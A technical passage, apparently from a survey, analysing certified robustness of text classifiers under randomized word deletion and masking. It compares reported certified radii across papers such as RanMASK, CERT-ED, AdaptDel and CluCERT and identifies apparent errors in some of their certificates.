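For the ten texts, certified accuracy at one to five words is 60%, 50%, 40%, 20% and 10%, which adds up to 1.8. The other two means have no such link to certified accuracy. A model can raise the mean of 2.4 by making its wrong answers more robust, and it can raise the mean of 2.57 by misclassifying the texts on which it is least robust.

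Medians are just as sensitive to the definition:

| Summary of the ten texts | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest budget at which at least half of the texts count | 2 |
| Largest budget at which more than half of the texts count | 1 |
| Median radius, with errors and the abstention as zero | 1.5 |
| Median radius, with wrong answers keeping their radii | 2.5 |
| Median radius among correct texts | 3 |

The 1 and the 2 differ because exactly half of the texts count at a budget of two words. Exact ties like this are rare in a test set of thousands. The treatment of errors matters for test sets of any size, especially when a model makes many errors.

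A single summary also cannot show how the radii are spread. Compare the classifier in the example, here called A, with two others tested on ten texts. Classifier B gets every text right, with a radius of 9 on two of them and 0 on the other eight. Classifier C gets nine right, all with a radius of 2. All three have a mean radius of 1.8, with errors as zero:

| Budget | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
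| 0 words | 70% | 100% | 90% |
| 1 word | 60% | 20% | 90% |
| 2 words | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| 3 words | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 5 words | 10% | 20% | 0% |

C is by far the best against an attacker who can change two words, but useless against one who can change three. The largest budget at which at least half of the texts count is 2 for both A and C, so this measure doesn't distinguish them.

The median certified radius does not exist for a model that is right less than half of the time. Cohen and colleagues trained a photograph classifier with a noise level of $\sigma = 1$ that has 44% clean accuracy, so less than half of the test set counts at any radius. Yet it has 12% certified accuracy at a radius of 3. Their classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ reaches nearly half at a radius of 0.5 but certifies nothing beyond about 0.95. The second classifier is better by the median, but none of its guarantees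 cover an attacker with a budget of 1.

For certified cardinality, a median makes more sense than a mean. Each further edit multiplies the count by a million or more, so the mean count for the ten texts would depend almost entirely on the one with a radius of 5.

### Approximate certified accuracy

Cohen and colleagues call their published scores *approximate* certified accuracy. They want to know the share of test examples on which the ideal smoothed classifier is right and stays right within the budget. Because they rely on random samples, they can only count the examples their procedure certifies, and each certificate may be wrong with probability up to $\alpha$.

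The count can be too low because the proofs are conservative, but false certificates can also make it too high. Only a text that isn't robust can receive a false certificate, so the number of such texts limits the overcount. Suppose that 580 out of 1,000 texts are robust and $\alpha$ is 5%. The other 420 would receive at most 21 false certificates on average, which could raise the score from 58% to about 60%.

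Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for this. Let $m$ be the number of test examples and $Y$ the number that the procedure classifies correctly and certifies at the budget. With probability at least $1-\rho$, the true share is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{Y}{m}-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\rho)}{m}}-\frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{3m}\right)$$

Subtracting $\alpha$ removes the false certificates we would expect if no example were robust. The next two terms allow for a run that, by chance, has more of them than average. Dividing by $1-\alpha$ raises the score slightly, because robust examples cannot produce false certificates.

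To test how much the correction matters, they certified 500 ImageNet photographs with both $\alpha$ and $\rho$ set to 0.001 and plotted the corrected and uncorrected curves together. The curves almost overlapped. By the formula, the correction lowers a score of 49% to 48.0%. They considered the difference negligible and reported uncorrected scores everywhere else.

That conclusion depends on a small $\alpha$, as Cohen and colleagues note, and text papers often use a larger one. With $\alpha$ at 5%, as in *CERT-ED*, a score of 60% on 1,000 texts falls to 55.0% after correction at the same $\rho$. Even an unlimited number of test texts would raise the corrected score only to 57.9%. With $\alpha$ at 0.1%, the corrected score on 1,000 texts would be 59.4%.

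The correction can be as large as the gap between two methods. On IMDB, SAFER scored 81.16% and the interval method 79.74%. Ye and colleagues used 1,250 reviews and an $\alpha$ of 1%, so with $\rho$ at 0.001, the formula lowers SAFER's score to 79.7%. The interval method's certificates are deterministic and need no correction. SAFER's lead is therefore not guaranteed at that confidence level. This doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, because the formula assumes close to the worst case and the real number of false certificates is probably much smaller.

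The correction also applies to only one budget at a time. For ten points on a curve to hold simultaneously at 99.9% confidence, one can divide $\rho$ by ten, which makes each correction slightly larger.

### Small test subsets

Because certification is slow, many papers certify only part of a test set. Cohen and colleagues certified every hundredth image in the ImageNet validation set. Even if every certificate is right, such a score has a sampling error. For a score $s$ on $m$ randomly chosen examples, the usual 95% margin is

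$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{m}}$$

The table compares this margin with the correction for false certificates, using $\rho = 0.001$ throughout:

| Result | Test examples | Reported score | After correction | Sampling margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, ImageNet, radius 0.5 | 500 | 49% | 48.0% | ±4.4 points |
| SAFER, IMDB, convolutional network | 1,250 | 81.16% | 79.7% | ±2.2 points |
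| SAFER, Amazon, convolutional network | 6,500 | 24.92% | 23.7% | ±1.1 points |
| Jia and colleagues, IMDB, convolutional network | 1,000 | 74.2% | Not needed | ±2.7 points |
| LipsLev, Fake-News, one character edit | 50 | 87.33% | Not needed | ±9 points |

For the photographs, the sampling margin is about four times the correction. For SAFER on Amazon reviews, the correction is slightly larger than the margin, because the test subset is bigger and $\alpha$ is ten times as high. Deterministic certificates need no correction, but their scores have the same sampling margin as any other. On Fake-News, each of the 50 articles counts for two points, so a difference of a few points between methods means little.

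When two methods are tested on the same texts, comparing their separate margins of error understates the evidence for a difference, because a text that is easy for one method is usually easy for the other. The comparison should instead use the number of texts that only one method certifies. SAFER's lead of 1.42 points over the interval method amounts to about 18 of 1,250 reviews. If SAFER alone certified 29 reviews and the interval method alone certified 11, that would be strong evidence of a real difference. If the numbers were 109 and 91, chance could easily explain the lead. Both cases produce the same two percentages, so readers can't tell them apart unless a paper publishes its results text by text.

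## How clean accuracy trades against certified accuracy

Every smoothing method has a noise setting, such as the share of words it deletes, which researchers normally fix before certification. A higher deletion rate makes a random sample less likely to contain an altered word, so the method can certify larger radii. It also leaves the base classifier fewer words to use, so the smoothed classifier tends to make more mistakes on unaltered texts.

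### The two effects of more noise

Even with a unanimous vote, the deletion certificate covers $r$ edits only if $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ is above one half. That means

$$r < \log_{p_{\text{del}}} \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (1/p_{\text{del}})}$$

At a deletion rate of 80%, the logarithm is 3.11, so no text can have a radius above 3, however good the classifier is. Rates of 60% and 70% give 1.36 and 1.94, so the maximum radius is 1 for both. At 50%, the logarithm is exactly 1, but a single substitution could produce a tie, so the maximum radius is 0.

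More noise also lowers the share of votes that a text needs for a given radius. With two classes, a certificate for $r$ edits requires a top-class probability above $1.5 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. For one edit, this threshold is 90% at a deletion rate of 60%, 70% at a rate of 80%, and 55% at a rate of 95%. The highest rate would be best for every edit budget if added noise never made the votes worse.

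An invented example shows how the votes get worse. Suppose a positive review contains $k$ telling words, and the base classifier answers "positive" if it sees at least one of them and "negative" otherwise. A sample misses all of them with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,k}$, so "positive" gets $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,k}$ of the votes. The table gives the certified radius, ignoring sampling error:

| Deletion rate | 3 telling words | 10 telling words | 40 telling words |
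|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | Wrong answer | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | Wrong answer | 1 | 6 |
| 95% | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | 9 |
| 99% | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |

The best deletion rate depends on how many telling words a review has. The review with 40 benefits from every increase up to 95%, while the one with 10 does best at 80%. No deletion rate gives the review with three a certificate for even one edit.

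### Measured accuracy at seven deletion rates

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues trained and tested a RoBERTa classifier at seven deletion rates on each of five data sets. Each cell below gives the clean accuracy and the median certified radius in word edits:

| Deletion rate | Ceiling | AG-News | IMDB | Spam-assassin | LUN | SatNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | – | 94.84% | 93.47% | 98.02% | 99.16% | 94.22% |
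| 50% | 0 | 94.76%, 0 | 94.34%, 0 | 98.19%, 0 | 99.29%, 0 | 94.97%, 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 95.07%, 1 | 93.16%, 1 | 98.49%, 1 | 99.33%, 1 | 96.53%, 1 |
| 70% | 1 | 94.58%, 1 | 93.00%, 1 | 98.23%, 1 | 99.40%, 1 | 95.03%, 1 |
| 80% | 3 | 93.33%, 2 | 89.60%, 1 | 97.81%, 3 | 98.85%, 3 | 95.60%, 2 |
| 90% | 6 | 91.72%, 3 | 88.26%, 2 | 97.81%, 6 | 98.28%, 6 | 93.18%, 5 |
| 95% | 13 | 87.75%, 3 | 85.58%, 3 | 97.81%, 10 | 96.11%, 10 | 92.07%, 8 |
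| 99% | 68 | 25.05%, 0 | 68.02%, 6 | 84.19%, 25 | 86.89%, 19 | 85.81%, 16 |

At rates up to 70%, smoothing lowers clean accuracy by at most half a point, and on three data sets it raises it slightly. The median radius stays at its maximum throughout this range, though that maximum is only one edit.

The data sets differ much more at rates of 80% and above. On Spam-assassin, raising the rate from 80% to 95% increases the median radius from 3 to 10 with no loss of clean accuracy. On AG-News, raising it from 90% to 95% lowers clean accuracy by four points and leaves the median radius at 3.

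At a 99% deletion rate, accuracy on AG-News is no better than guessing among its four topics. The average item has 38 words, and 68% of its samples are empty, so the label that the base classifier gives to an empty text wins the vote, whatever the item is about. Such a classifier is very hard to attack because it hardly depends on its input. Its median radius is nevertheless 0, presumably because misclassified items are assigned a radius of 0.

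### Text length and telling words

Text length explains part of the difference between data sets. Huang and colleagues also split each test set into four groups by length, which holds the task fixed. A 90% deletion rate lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points in the shortest quarter of AG-News, where texts average 27 words, and by 2.8 points in the longest, where they average 51. The median certificate covers about two edits in the shortest quarter and four in the longest, judging by the number of texts each covers.

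At a deletion rate of 95%, smoothing lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points on IMDB and 0.2 points on Spam-assassin, and the median certified radius is 3 edits on IMDB and 10 on Spam-assassin. Text length cannot explain this gap, because the texts average 231 words on IMDB and 228 on Spam-assassin. At the 90% rate, the median radius is about 3 edits for the longest quarter of IMDB reviews (461 words) and about 5 for the shortest quarter of the spam set (74 words).

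A likely reason, as Huang and colleagues note, is that sentiment can depend on a single word. A review may have 200 words about the plot and only one sentence of judgment, which a 23-word sample can easily miss. A spam message probably has suspicious words throughout. This explanation fits the invented example, but Huang and colleagues did not test it directly. The spam set is also easier in general, since the unsmoothed model gets 98% right.

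The form of the noise also matters. RanMASK's placeholders preserve the length of the text and the positions of the remaining words. On the short AG-News items, RanMASK does slightly better than deletion at a 90% rate, with 92.43% clean accuracy and a median radius of 4, although its radius counts only substitutions. On IMDB at a 95% rate, its clean accuracy drops to 50.00%, which is chance level, while deletion still gets 85.58%. Both methods leave about the same number of words, so RanMASK's inputs still contained the evidence needed to classify the reviews. Huang and colleagues suspect that too many placeholders confuse the base model on long texts.

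### AdaptDel and the 30 orders of magnitude

*AdaptDel* deletes more from longer texts to try to improve the trade-off. Huang and colleagues tested it on IMDB, SpamAssassin, LUN and a set of Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, again with RoBERTa as the base classifier. They fixed the deletion rate at 90% for the two baselines, RanMASK and CERT-ED, and used 90% as AdaptDel's minimum. AdaptDel+'s rates were set automatically.

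The table gives clean accuracy and mean certified radius. (The published table has the wrong names on two data sets, which a comparison with the paper's other results corrects.)

| Data set | No smoothing | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.25% | 57.15%, 0.61 | 58.57%, 0.75 | 56.98%, 0.99 | 56.22%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.48% | 86.87%, 2.33 | 88.26%, 2.35 | 87.99%, 2.86 | 88.06%, 2.77 |
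| SpamAssassin | 98.02% | 97.65%, 5.09 | 97.81%, 5.03 | 97.73%, 6.25 | 96.93%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 99.16% | 97.91%, 4.83 | 98.20%, 4.94 | 97.88%, 5.65 | 95.09%, 10.69 |

AdaptDel's mean radius, counting misclassified texts as zero, is 14% to 32% larger than CERT-ED's, but its clean accuracy is 0.1 to 1.6 points lower. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the mean radius on SpamAssassin and LUN but adds only 3% on Yelp and 18% on IMDB. The gains in certified accuracy are largest for long texts. AdaptDel+ underperforms on the shortest quarter of LUN texts, which Huang and colleagues attribute to an unstable choice of deletion rates.

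AdaptDel+ increases the median number of texts covered by up to 30 orders of magnitude over CERT-ED. The gain is largest on SpamAssassin, where the median rises from $10^{38.66}$ to $10^{72.74}$, which corresponds to an increase from 6 edits to about 11.

Most of this gain comes from using a higher deletion rate, not from varying it with length. When Huang and colleagues raised the fixed rate to 95% in *CERT-ED*, the median on the same data rose to 10 edits, or $10^{67.04}$ texts, with 97.81% clean accuracy. AdaptDel+ adds about one more edit, and its clean accuracy is 0.9 points lower. On LUN, the fixed 95% rate gives $10^{61.44}$ texts and 96.11% clean accuracy, while AdaptDel+ gives $10^{66.90}$ and 95.09%, which is again about one more edit and about one point less clean accuracy.

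With a 95% minimum, AdaptDel has a median of $10^{69.84}$ texts on SpamAssassin, which is better than the fixed rate by less than one edit. On IMDB, its median is slightly lower than the fixed rate's. The median understates the benefit because the longest texts gain the most.

The trade-off remains when the deletion rate adapts to text length. When Huang and colleagues raised AdaptDel's minimum rate from 50% to 95%, the mean radius on SpamAssassin rose from 0.53 to 11.58 and clean accuracy fell by only half a point. On Yelp, the same change raised the mean radius from 0.16 to 1.41 and lowered clean accuracy from 67.89% to 48.40%. Telling a three-star review from a four-star one probably requires more of the text than recognising spam does.

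The larger certificates also didn't make AdaptDel noticeably harder to attack. On 200 IMDB reviews, its accuracy under five attacks ranged from 48.5% to 66.5%, compared with 53.0% to 69.0% for CERT-ED. With so few reviews, these differences could be due to chance.

### Why the curves cross

Take ten positive reviews from the invented example, of which three have 3 telling words, three have 10 and four have 40. Certified accuracy at each budget is then:

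| Deletion rate | 0 edits | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits | 6 edits | 9 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 70% | 70% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| 95% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Best at each budget | 100% | 70% | 70% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The curve for the lowest deletion rate starts highest because the classifier sees more words, but it also drops to zero first because that rate can certify the fewest edits. The curves for higher rates start lower and extend further, so they cross it. The AG-News curves must cross in this way. At a 60% deletion rate, certified accuracy starts at 95.07% and must be zero at two edits. At 90%, it starts at 91.72% and is still about 50% at three edits.

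The last row combines results from different models. Its 100% comes from the model with a 60% rate, which certifies nothing beyond one edit, and its 40% at nine edits comes from the model with a 95% rate, which gets six of the ten reviews wrong. A user has to choose one model and gets that model's accuracy at every budget, so a paper that plots only the best value at each budget makes the trade-off look milder than it is.

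Choosing a rate separately for each text creates the same problem. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suggests trying several masking rates for a given text and budget. If a text counts as certified whenever any of these rates certifies it, the certificates belong to different smoothed classifiers. A deployed model would have to choose the rate from a text that an attacker may already have altered, so it might not choose the rate that certified the original text. AdaptDel also varies its rate by text, but its proof accounts for the attacker's effect on the rate.

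### Choosing a rate for a required budget

The choice should start from the attack that the model has to withstand. For a budget of $r$ edits, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Set the lowest acceptable clean accuracy.
2. Rule out every deletion rate at or below $2^{-1/r}$, because its ceiling is below $r$. For 3 edits this excludes rates up to 79.4%, for 5 edits up to 87.1%, and for 10 edits up to 93.3%.
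3. For several higher rates, train a base classifier on texts with that share of words missing, and certify a validation set, meaning labelled texts kept out of both training and the final test.
4. Among the rates with acceptable clean accuracy, choose the one with the highest certified accuracy at $r$.
5. Certify the test set once, at the chosen rate.

A deletion rate just above the minimum is rarely the best, because it requires a nearly unanimous vote. With two classes and a budget of 3 edits, the winning class needs more than 98.8% of the votes at an 80% deletion rate, but only 77.1% at 90% and 64.3% at 95%. On AG-News, fewer than half of the texts have a certified radius of at least 3 at the 80% rate. At least about half do at 90% and at 95%, and clean accuracy is four points higher at 90% than at 95%. A spam filter that has to withstand 10 edits could use 95%.

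The validation set is needed because the highest of several measured scores is usually partly due to luck. With 1,000 texts, each score can easily be off by two or three points, so choosing the best rate on the test set would make the published figure slightly too high.

For AdaptDel+, Huang and colleagues set a certified accuracy to maintain, 40% on Yelp and 75% on the other data sets, and searched for the number of remaining words that gives the largest radius at that accuracy. They searched each length group separately, using up to 200 texts per group and only 256 samples per certificate. To avoid training a new model for each deletion rate, they trained one model on texts with between 70% and 99% of the words deleted. The search took 8 to 12 hours on one graphics processor for each data set. They took the texts from the training data, where a classifier tends to be more confident than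 on new texts, so some of the chosen rates may be too high.

### Fine-tuning and filling in the hidden words

A classifier can do badly on a noised text because it wasn't trained on such texts or because the noise removed the words that held the evidence. Training on noised texts can fix only the first problem.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their base classifiers on texts with deleted words and say this works better, but *CERT-ED* doesn't compare them with classifiers that weren't fine-tuned this way. Other results suggest the benefit is large. On AG-News at a 90% deletion rate, their fine-tuned model lost 3.1 points, while the LipsLev network, which was apparently not retrained, lost 26.6. Fine-tuning may account for only part of the gap, because the models and the deleted units also differ.

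Fine-tuning a large language model is expensive, and it is impossible for a user without access to the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues avoid it with a method called Self-Denoise, which masks random words, prompts the model to fill the gaps so that the text reads fluently, and then has the same model classify the completed text. The masking certificate still holds because its proof works for any base classifier, and the filling step becomes part of that classifier. The ceiling for a given masking rate stays the same, so the method can help only by improving the votes.

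Self-Denoise, which fills in the masked words, was tested with Alpaca, an openly available language model, without any fine-tuning. On SST-2, clean accuracy was 89.0% for Alpaca alone, 84.0% with RanMASK and 90.0% with Self-Denoise. On AG-News, the figures were 85.0%, 82.0% and 84.0%. Filling in the words recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to masking. All the accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test sample of about 200 texts, so gaps of two or three points are uncertain.

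Zhang and colleagues also report gains in certified accuracy over RanMASK of 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG-News, with a budget of 5% of the words. These gains are probably relative rather than in percentage points, since their other comparisons are relative. The baseline was RanMASK without its usual fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether filling in words helps a model already fine-tuned on masked text.

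Filling in masked words works less well at the high masking rates that large radii require. The language model has to guess the missing words from the few that remain, so it cannot recover evidence that was in the hidden words, and a fluent guess may change the meaning. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) reports that filling in is better at low masking rates and that removing the placeholders is much better at high ones. With the placeholders removed, the classifier reads the same kind of shortened text as in deletion smoothing.

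Filling in the masked words based on the originals could preserve more of the meaning, but an attacker's word could then influence its own replacement, and the masking proof would fail. The strength of *CluCERT*'s guarantee therefore depends on how Wang and colleagues choose their synonyms.

Replacing words at random can reduce accuracy more than deleting them. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports results for a classifier that reads images together with text prompts. Replacing random words throughout the prompt lowered its accuracy from 100% to 75.71% at a replacement rate of 10%, 32.38% at 25% and 3.81% at 50%. CERT-ED's classifiers lost almost no accuracy when half of the words were deleted. The tasks differ, but replacement can add misleading evidence as well as removing the original words.

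Accuracy fell much less under a narrower budget, in which the attacker could change only a suffix added to the prompt. The noise could then leave the prompt itself intact, and accuracy at the 50% rate was 88.84%. The resulting guarantee does not cover changes to the rest of the prompt.

Another method, from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), saves computation by accepting a weaker guarantee. It replaces the usual certificate with a test that takes less computation but may pass some unsafe predictions, and uses a set of unlabelled inputs to keep the average rate of such mistakes below a chosen limit. For photographs, with a limit of 5%, 56.11% of predictions passed the test using 51 model runs per image, while ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% using 2,000. The saving could make smoothing practical for large language models, but the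 noise still reduces clean accuracy because the underlying smoothed classifier is the same.

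## Checking whether a reported figure is a valid guarantee

A published radius is a guarantee only if the proof covers the classifier that the researchers ran. Readers can partly test this without the code by comparing figures for the same method across papers and by checking each figure against the largest radius the method allows.

### RanMASK on AG-News

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) presented RanMASK, which hides random words, in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. On AG-News, with RoBERTa as the base classifier and 80% of the words hidden, they reported 92.0% clean accuracy and a median certified radius of 3 words. Gietz and Kalita (2024) list the same two figures in *MaskPure* next to results for their own method. Huang and colleagues reran RanMASK for *CERT-ED*, also with RoBERTa and 80% of the words hidden, and got 93.91% clean accuracy and a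 median radius of 2 words. In *CluCERT*, Wang and colleagues report a mean radius of 2.78 for RanMASK.

The figure of 2.78 is not comparable with the other two because it is a mean, the base classifier is ChatGPT-3.5, and a language model shortened the texts before certification. *CluCERT* doesn't state the masking rate, but it was probably well above 80%. At 80%, radii can't exceed about 3, so with a mean of 2.78 the standard deviation could be at most 0.8. The reported coefficient of variation, 0.88, implies a standard deviation of about 2.4.

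The medians of 3 and 2 need another explanation. Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 samples per certificate and Huang and colleagues 4,000, but this difference matters little, because after a unanimous vote the lower bound on the top-class probability is above 0.999 with either number. Zeng and colleagues also tested 1,000 random texts instead of the whole test set, which could change the median only if the share of texts with a radius of at least 3 were close to half. A weaker base classifier is also an unlikely cause, since the rerun had the higher clean accuracy.

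Rounding can change the radius by a whole word. An average AG-News item has 38 words, and 20% of 38 is 7.6, so the method has to keep either 7 or 8. The table gives the share of samples that contain at least one changed word:

| Words changed | 7 words kept | 8 words kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

No certificate is possible once half of the possible masked copies contain a changed word. For a 38-word text, this limits the radius to 2 changed words if each copy keeps 8 words, and to 3 if each keeps 7. The formula in *CluCERT* rounds the number of kept words down to 7, while the formula in the RanMASK paper rounds it to the nearest whole number, 8. RanMASK therefore cannot certify three changed words in this text under its own formula, even with a unanimous vote.

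### A count that goes one too far

The same check works at the other masking rates that Zeng and colleagues tested. The middle column is the largest radius possible for a 38-word text under their rounding rule:

| Masking rate | Largest possible radius | Published median |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 1 | 2 |
| 65% | 1 | 2 |
| 70% | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 2 | 3 |
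| 85% | 3 | 4 |
| 90% | 5 | 5 |
| 95% | 10 | 5 |

At rates from 40% to 85%, the published median is always one more than the maximum. Rounding varies with text length, which could explain the excess at some rates, such as 80%. It cannot explain the excess at 40%, where every sample shows about 60% of the words, so any single changed word appears in more than half of the samples. At 60%, 65% and 75%, rounding could explain the excess only for texts of about a dozen words or fewer.

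The likely cause is an off-by-one error in the paper's printed certification algorithm. The algorithm starts with a budget of zero words and adds one each time the text passes the test. When the text fails, it returns the budget that failed. A text that passes at 0, 1 and 2 words and fails at 3 therefore gets a radius of 3 instead of 2. The code behind the table may differ from the printed version, but the figures fit this error closely.

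Subtracting one gives a median of 2 at an 80% masking rate, as in the rerun by Huang and colleagues. The main results in the RanMASK abstract would drop from five words to four on AG-News and from two to one on SST-2.

*MaskPure* seems to have the same problem. The method uses a language model to fill in the masked words before classifying the text. Gietz and Kalita report a median radius of 1 on AG-News at a masking rate of 10%, where any changed word appears in about 90% of the samples. They note that RanMASK has the same median radius at a masking rate of 40%, and conclude that their method needs less masking, which saves computation. But the correct radius is zero in both cases, so the comparison shows no advantage.

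### Strong attack results at a radius of zero

*MaskPure* also shows that a classifier can do well against attacks without a certificate. For the attack experiments, Gietz and Kalita hid 30% of the words. One changed word then appears in about 70% of the samples, so they could not have certified any text against even one substitution. The classifier still labelled 84.0% of AG-News texts correctly under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms.

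Much of this resistance depends on which outputs the attacker can see. TextFooler changes one word at a time and keeps the changes that lower the correct class's score. In the 84.0% run, the classifier returned only the winning class, so the attacker could not detect a change that took some votes from that class but left it the winner. When the same system returned average class scores, its accuracy under attack was 53.5%.

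Zeng and colleagues had found a larger effect. With 5% of the words hidden, a RanMASK classifier had an attacked accuracy of 68.6% when it took a vote and 13.2% when it averaged scores. They recommended averaged scores for testing defences. High attacked accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a certificate is correct, because the attack may have lacked the information to guide its search.

### RanMASK's factor beta

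RanMASK also changes the masking bound. The usual worst-case proof assumes that every sample containing a changed word was a vote for the winning class and that the attacker takes them all. In reality some of those samples may have been votes for other classes, and the winner can't lose votes it never had. Zeng and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by a factor $\beta$, the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label on an original sample, given that the sample shows at least one of the positions the attacker changes. The winner's probability after the attack is then at least

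$$p - \beta D(d)$$

where $p$ is the top-class probability and $D(d)$ the share of samples that show a changed word.

This theorem is correct. The preprint of the same title by Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) gives the full proof in its main text, which otherwise follows the usual masking argument.

The value of $\beta$ depends on which words the attacker changes. A certificate has to hold for every choice, so it needs the largest possible $\beta$. For five changed words in a 40-word text, that means comparing 658,008 sets of positions. Zeng and colleagues instead estimated the average $\beta$ from 200 random sets of positions, with 10,000 masked samples for each set. This average was so close to $p$ that they used $p$ in place of $\beta$ for all their certificates. Gietz and Kalita used the same approximation.

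The close match was inevitable because every sample shows the same number of words. A random set of positions is therefore as likely to overlap a sample the classifier gets right as one it gets wrong, so the average of $\beta$ over all sets of positions equals $p$ exactly, for any text and any classifier. The experiment couldn't show whether the approximation is safe against an attacker, who does not choose positions at random.

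A seven-word review shows how it fails. Take "a warm witty tender gripping memorable film" and let each sample show one word. Suppose the base classifier answers "positive" for the five adjectives and "negative" for "a" and "film". The top-class probability is 5/7, or 0.71. With two changed words, 2/7 of the samples show a changed word, and the approximation gives

$$\frac{5}{7} - \frac{5}{7}\cdot\frac{2}{7} = \frac{25}{49} \approx 0.51$$

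This is above one half, so the review gets a certificate for two words. If the attacker misspells "warm" and "witty" so badly that the classifier outputs "negative" for both, only three of the seven samples still get the label "positive", and the prediction flips.

The review has 21 possible pairs of words. $\beta$ is 1 for the 10 pairs with two adjectives, 1/2 for the 10 pairs with one adjective, and 0 for the pair "a" and "film". The average is 15/21, or 5/7, which is the value the approximation assumes. But an attacker would pick two adjectives. With $\beta$ set to 1, the bound is 3/7 for two changed words and 4/7 for one, so the correct radius is 1.

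For the 40-word text with four words kept, ignoring sampling error, the approximation and the counting error have these effects:

| Top-class probability | Radius with $\beta = 1$ | Radius with $\beta = p$ | Radius the printed algorithm returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 1.00 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The approximation adds a word when the vote is divided but makes no difference when it is nearly unanimous. It also cannot raise the maximum, because $\beta$ is 1 when $p$ is 1, so it cannot be the reason for the impossible medians at low masking rates.

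Zeng and colleagues justify the factor by saying $\beta$ is "always positive and far less than 1". But a text gets a certificate only if $p$ is above one half, so under their approximation $\beta$ is also above one half, and it is close to 1 for a confident prediction. The approximation is probably most harmful for sentiment classification, where a few words often carry the evidence and an attacker's best choice of words is very different from a random one.

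Anyone who has the original vote counts can fix both problems without running the model again, by setting $\beta$ to 1, returning the last budget that passed, and recomputing every radius.

### CluCERT's factor gamma

*CluCERT* extends RanMASK by shortening the text with a language model, filling the gaps with synonyms, and counting only the votes from the largest group of similar samples. Its certificate also multiplies $D(d)$ by a factor $\gamma$, which plays the same role as $\beta$.

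Wang and colleagues define $\gamma$ as the largest probability, over all attacks within the budget and all samples that show a changed position, that the attack changes the sample's label. With this definition, the factor $\gamma$ keeps the bound valid but almost never improves it. The proof assumes that the words shown determine the rest of the sample. If the base classifier also always gives the same label to the same sample, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1. A single label change under any attack then makes $\gamma$ equal to 1, which gives the ordinary masking bound.

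To compute certificates, they replace $\gamma$ with the top-class probability, citing earlier work on $\beta$. They argue that only a fall in the top class's votes matters, and that it depends only on the original text. They then assume that whether a sample shows a changed word is roughly independent of whether the model classifies the original sample correctly. An attacker who targets the words the model relies on breaks that assumption, as in the seven-word review.

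With more than two classes, the formula can fail even if the assumption holds. *CluCERT* requires the winning class to lead every other class by more than $2\gamma D(d)$, which allows for votes lost by the winning class and gained by another. But the other class can also gain votes from the remaining classes, and the winning class's probability doesn't limit those gains.

Suppose a news classifier gives 49% of its votes to the correct topic and 17% to each of the other three. The text has 40 words, each sample shows four of them, and the attacker changes three, so about 28% of the samples contain a changed word. The correct topic leads by 0.32, which is more than $2 \times 0.49 \times 0.28 \approx 0.27$, so the prediction is certified under the formula. But if the affected samples have the same mix of labels as the rest and all switch to one rival, the correct topic falls to 35% and the rival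 rises to 40% and wins. The ordinary bound requires a lead of 0.55, so the prediction would not have been certified under it.

### Synonyms of the hidden words

The masking proof still holds if a language model fills the gaps using only the visible words, as in *MaskPure* and Self-Denoise. *MaskPure* assumes that the model always fills the same masked text in the same way. The proof also holds for random filling if the probabilities depend only on the visible words.

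In its formal definitions, *CluCERT* also fills the gaps from the masked text alone. Its implementation instead looks up the hidden word's synonyms in WordNet and words with similar vectors, which requires knowing the hidden word. Wang and colleagues chose this approach because it needs no calls to a language model. They estimate that it makes the method about 6.8 times as fast as Self-Denoise when generating 1,000 samples.

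In one of their own examples, a sentence calls an airline's response to delayed flights "thoughtful", and an attacker changes this word to "polite". When the word is hidden, the program might insert "considerate" in the original sentence and "civil" in the altered one. Every sample of the altered sentence then contains either the attacker's word or a substitute for it, so a single change can affect all the samples, and $D(d)$ no longer limits the damage.

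The proof assumes that the filling step is deterministic once the hidden positions are fixed, but the step must also return the same result for the original and altered texts whenever their visible words match. This would hold if the original word and its replacement had the same list of substitutes, but the certificate would then cover only replacements within such lists. If the lists only partly overlapped, Wang and colleagues would need a calculation like SAFER's, which measures the amount of overlap.

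### Discarding samples outside the largest cluster

After filling the gaps, *CluCERT* converts each sample into a vector, groups the vectors and keeps only the largest group. Wang and colleagues expect samples that preserve the meaning to fall in that group and distorted ones to scatter among the smaller groups.

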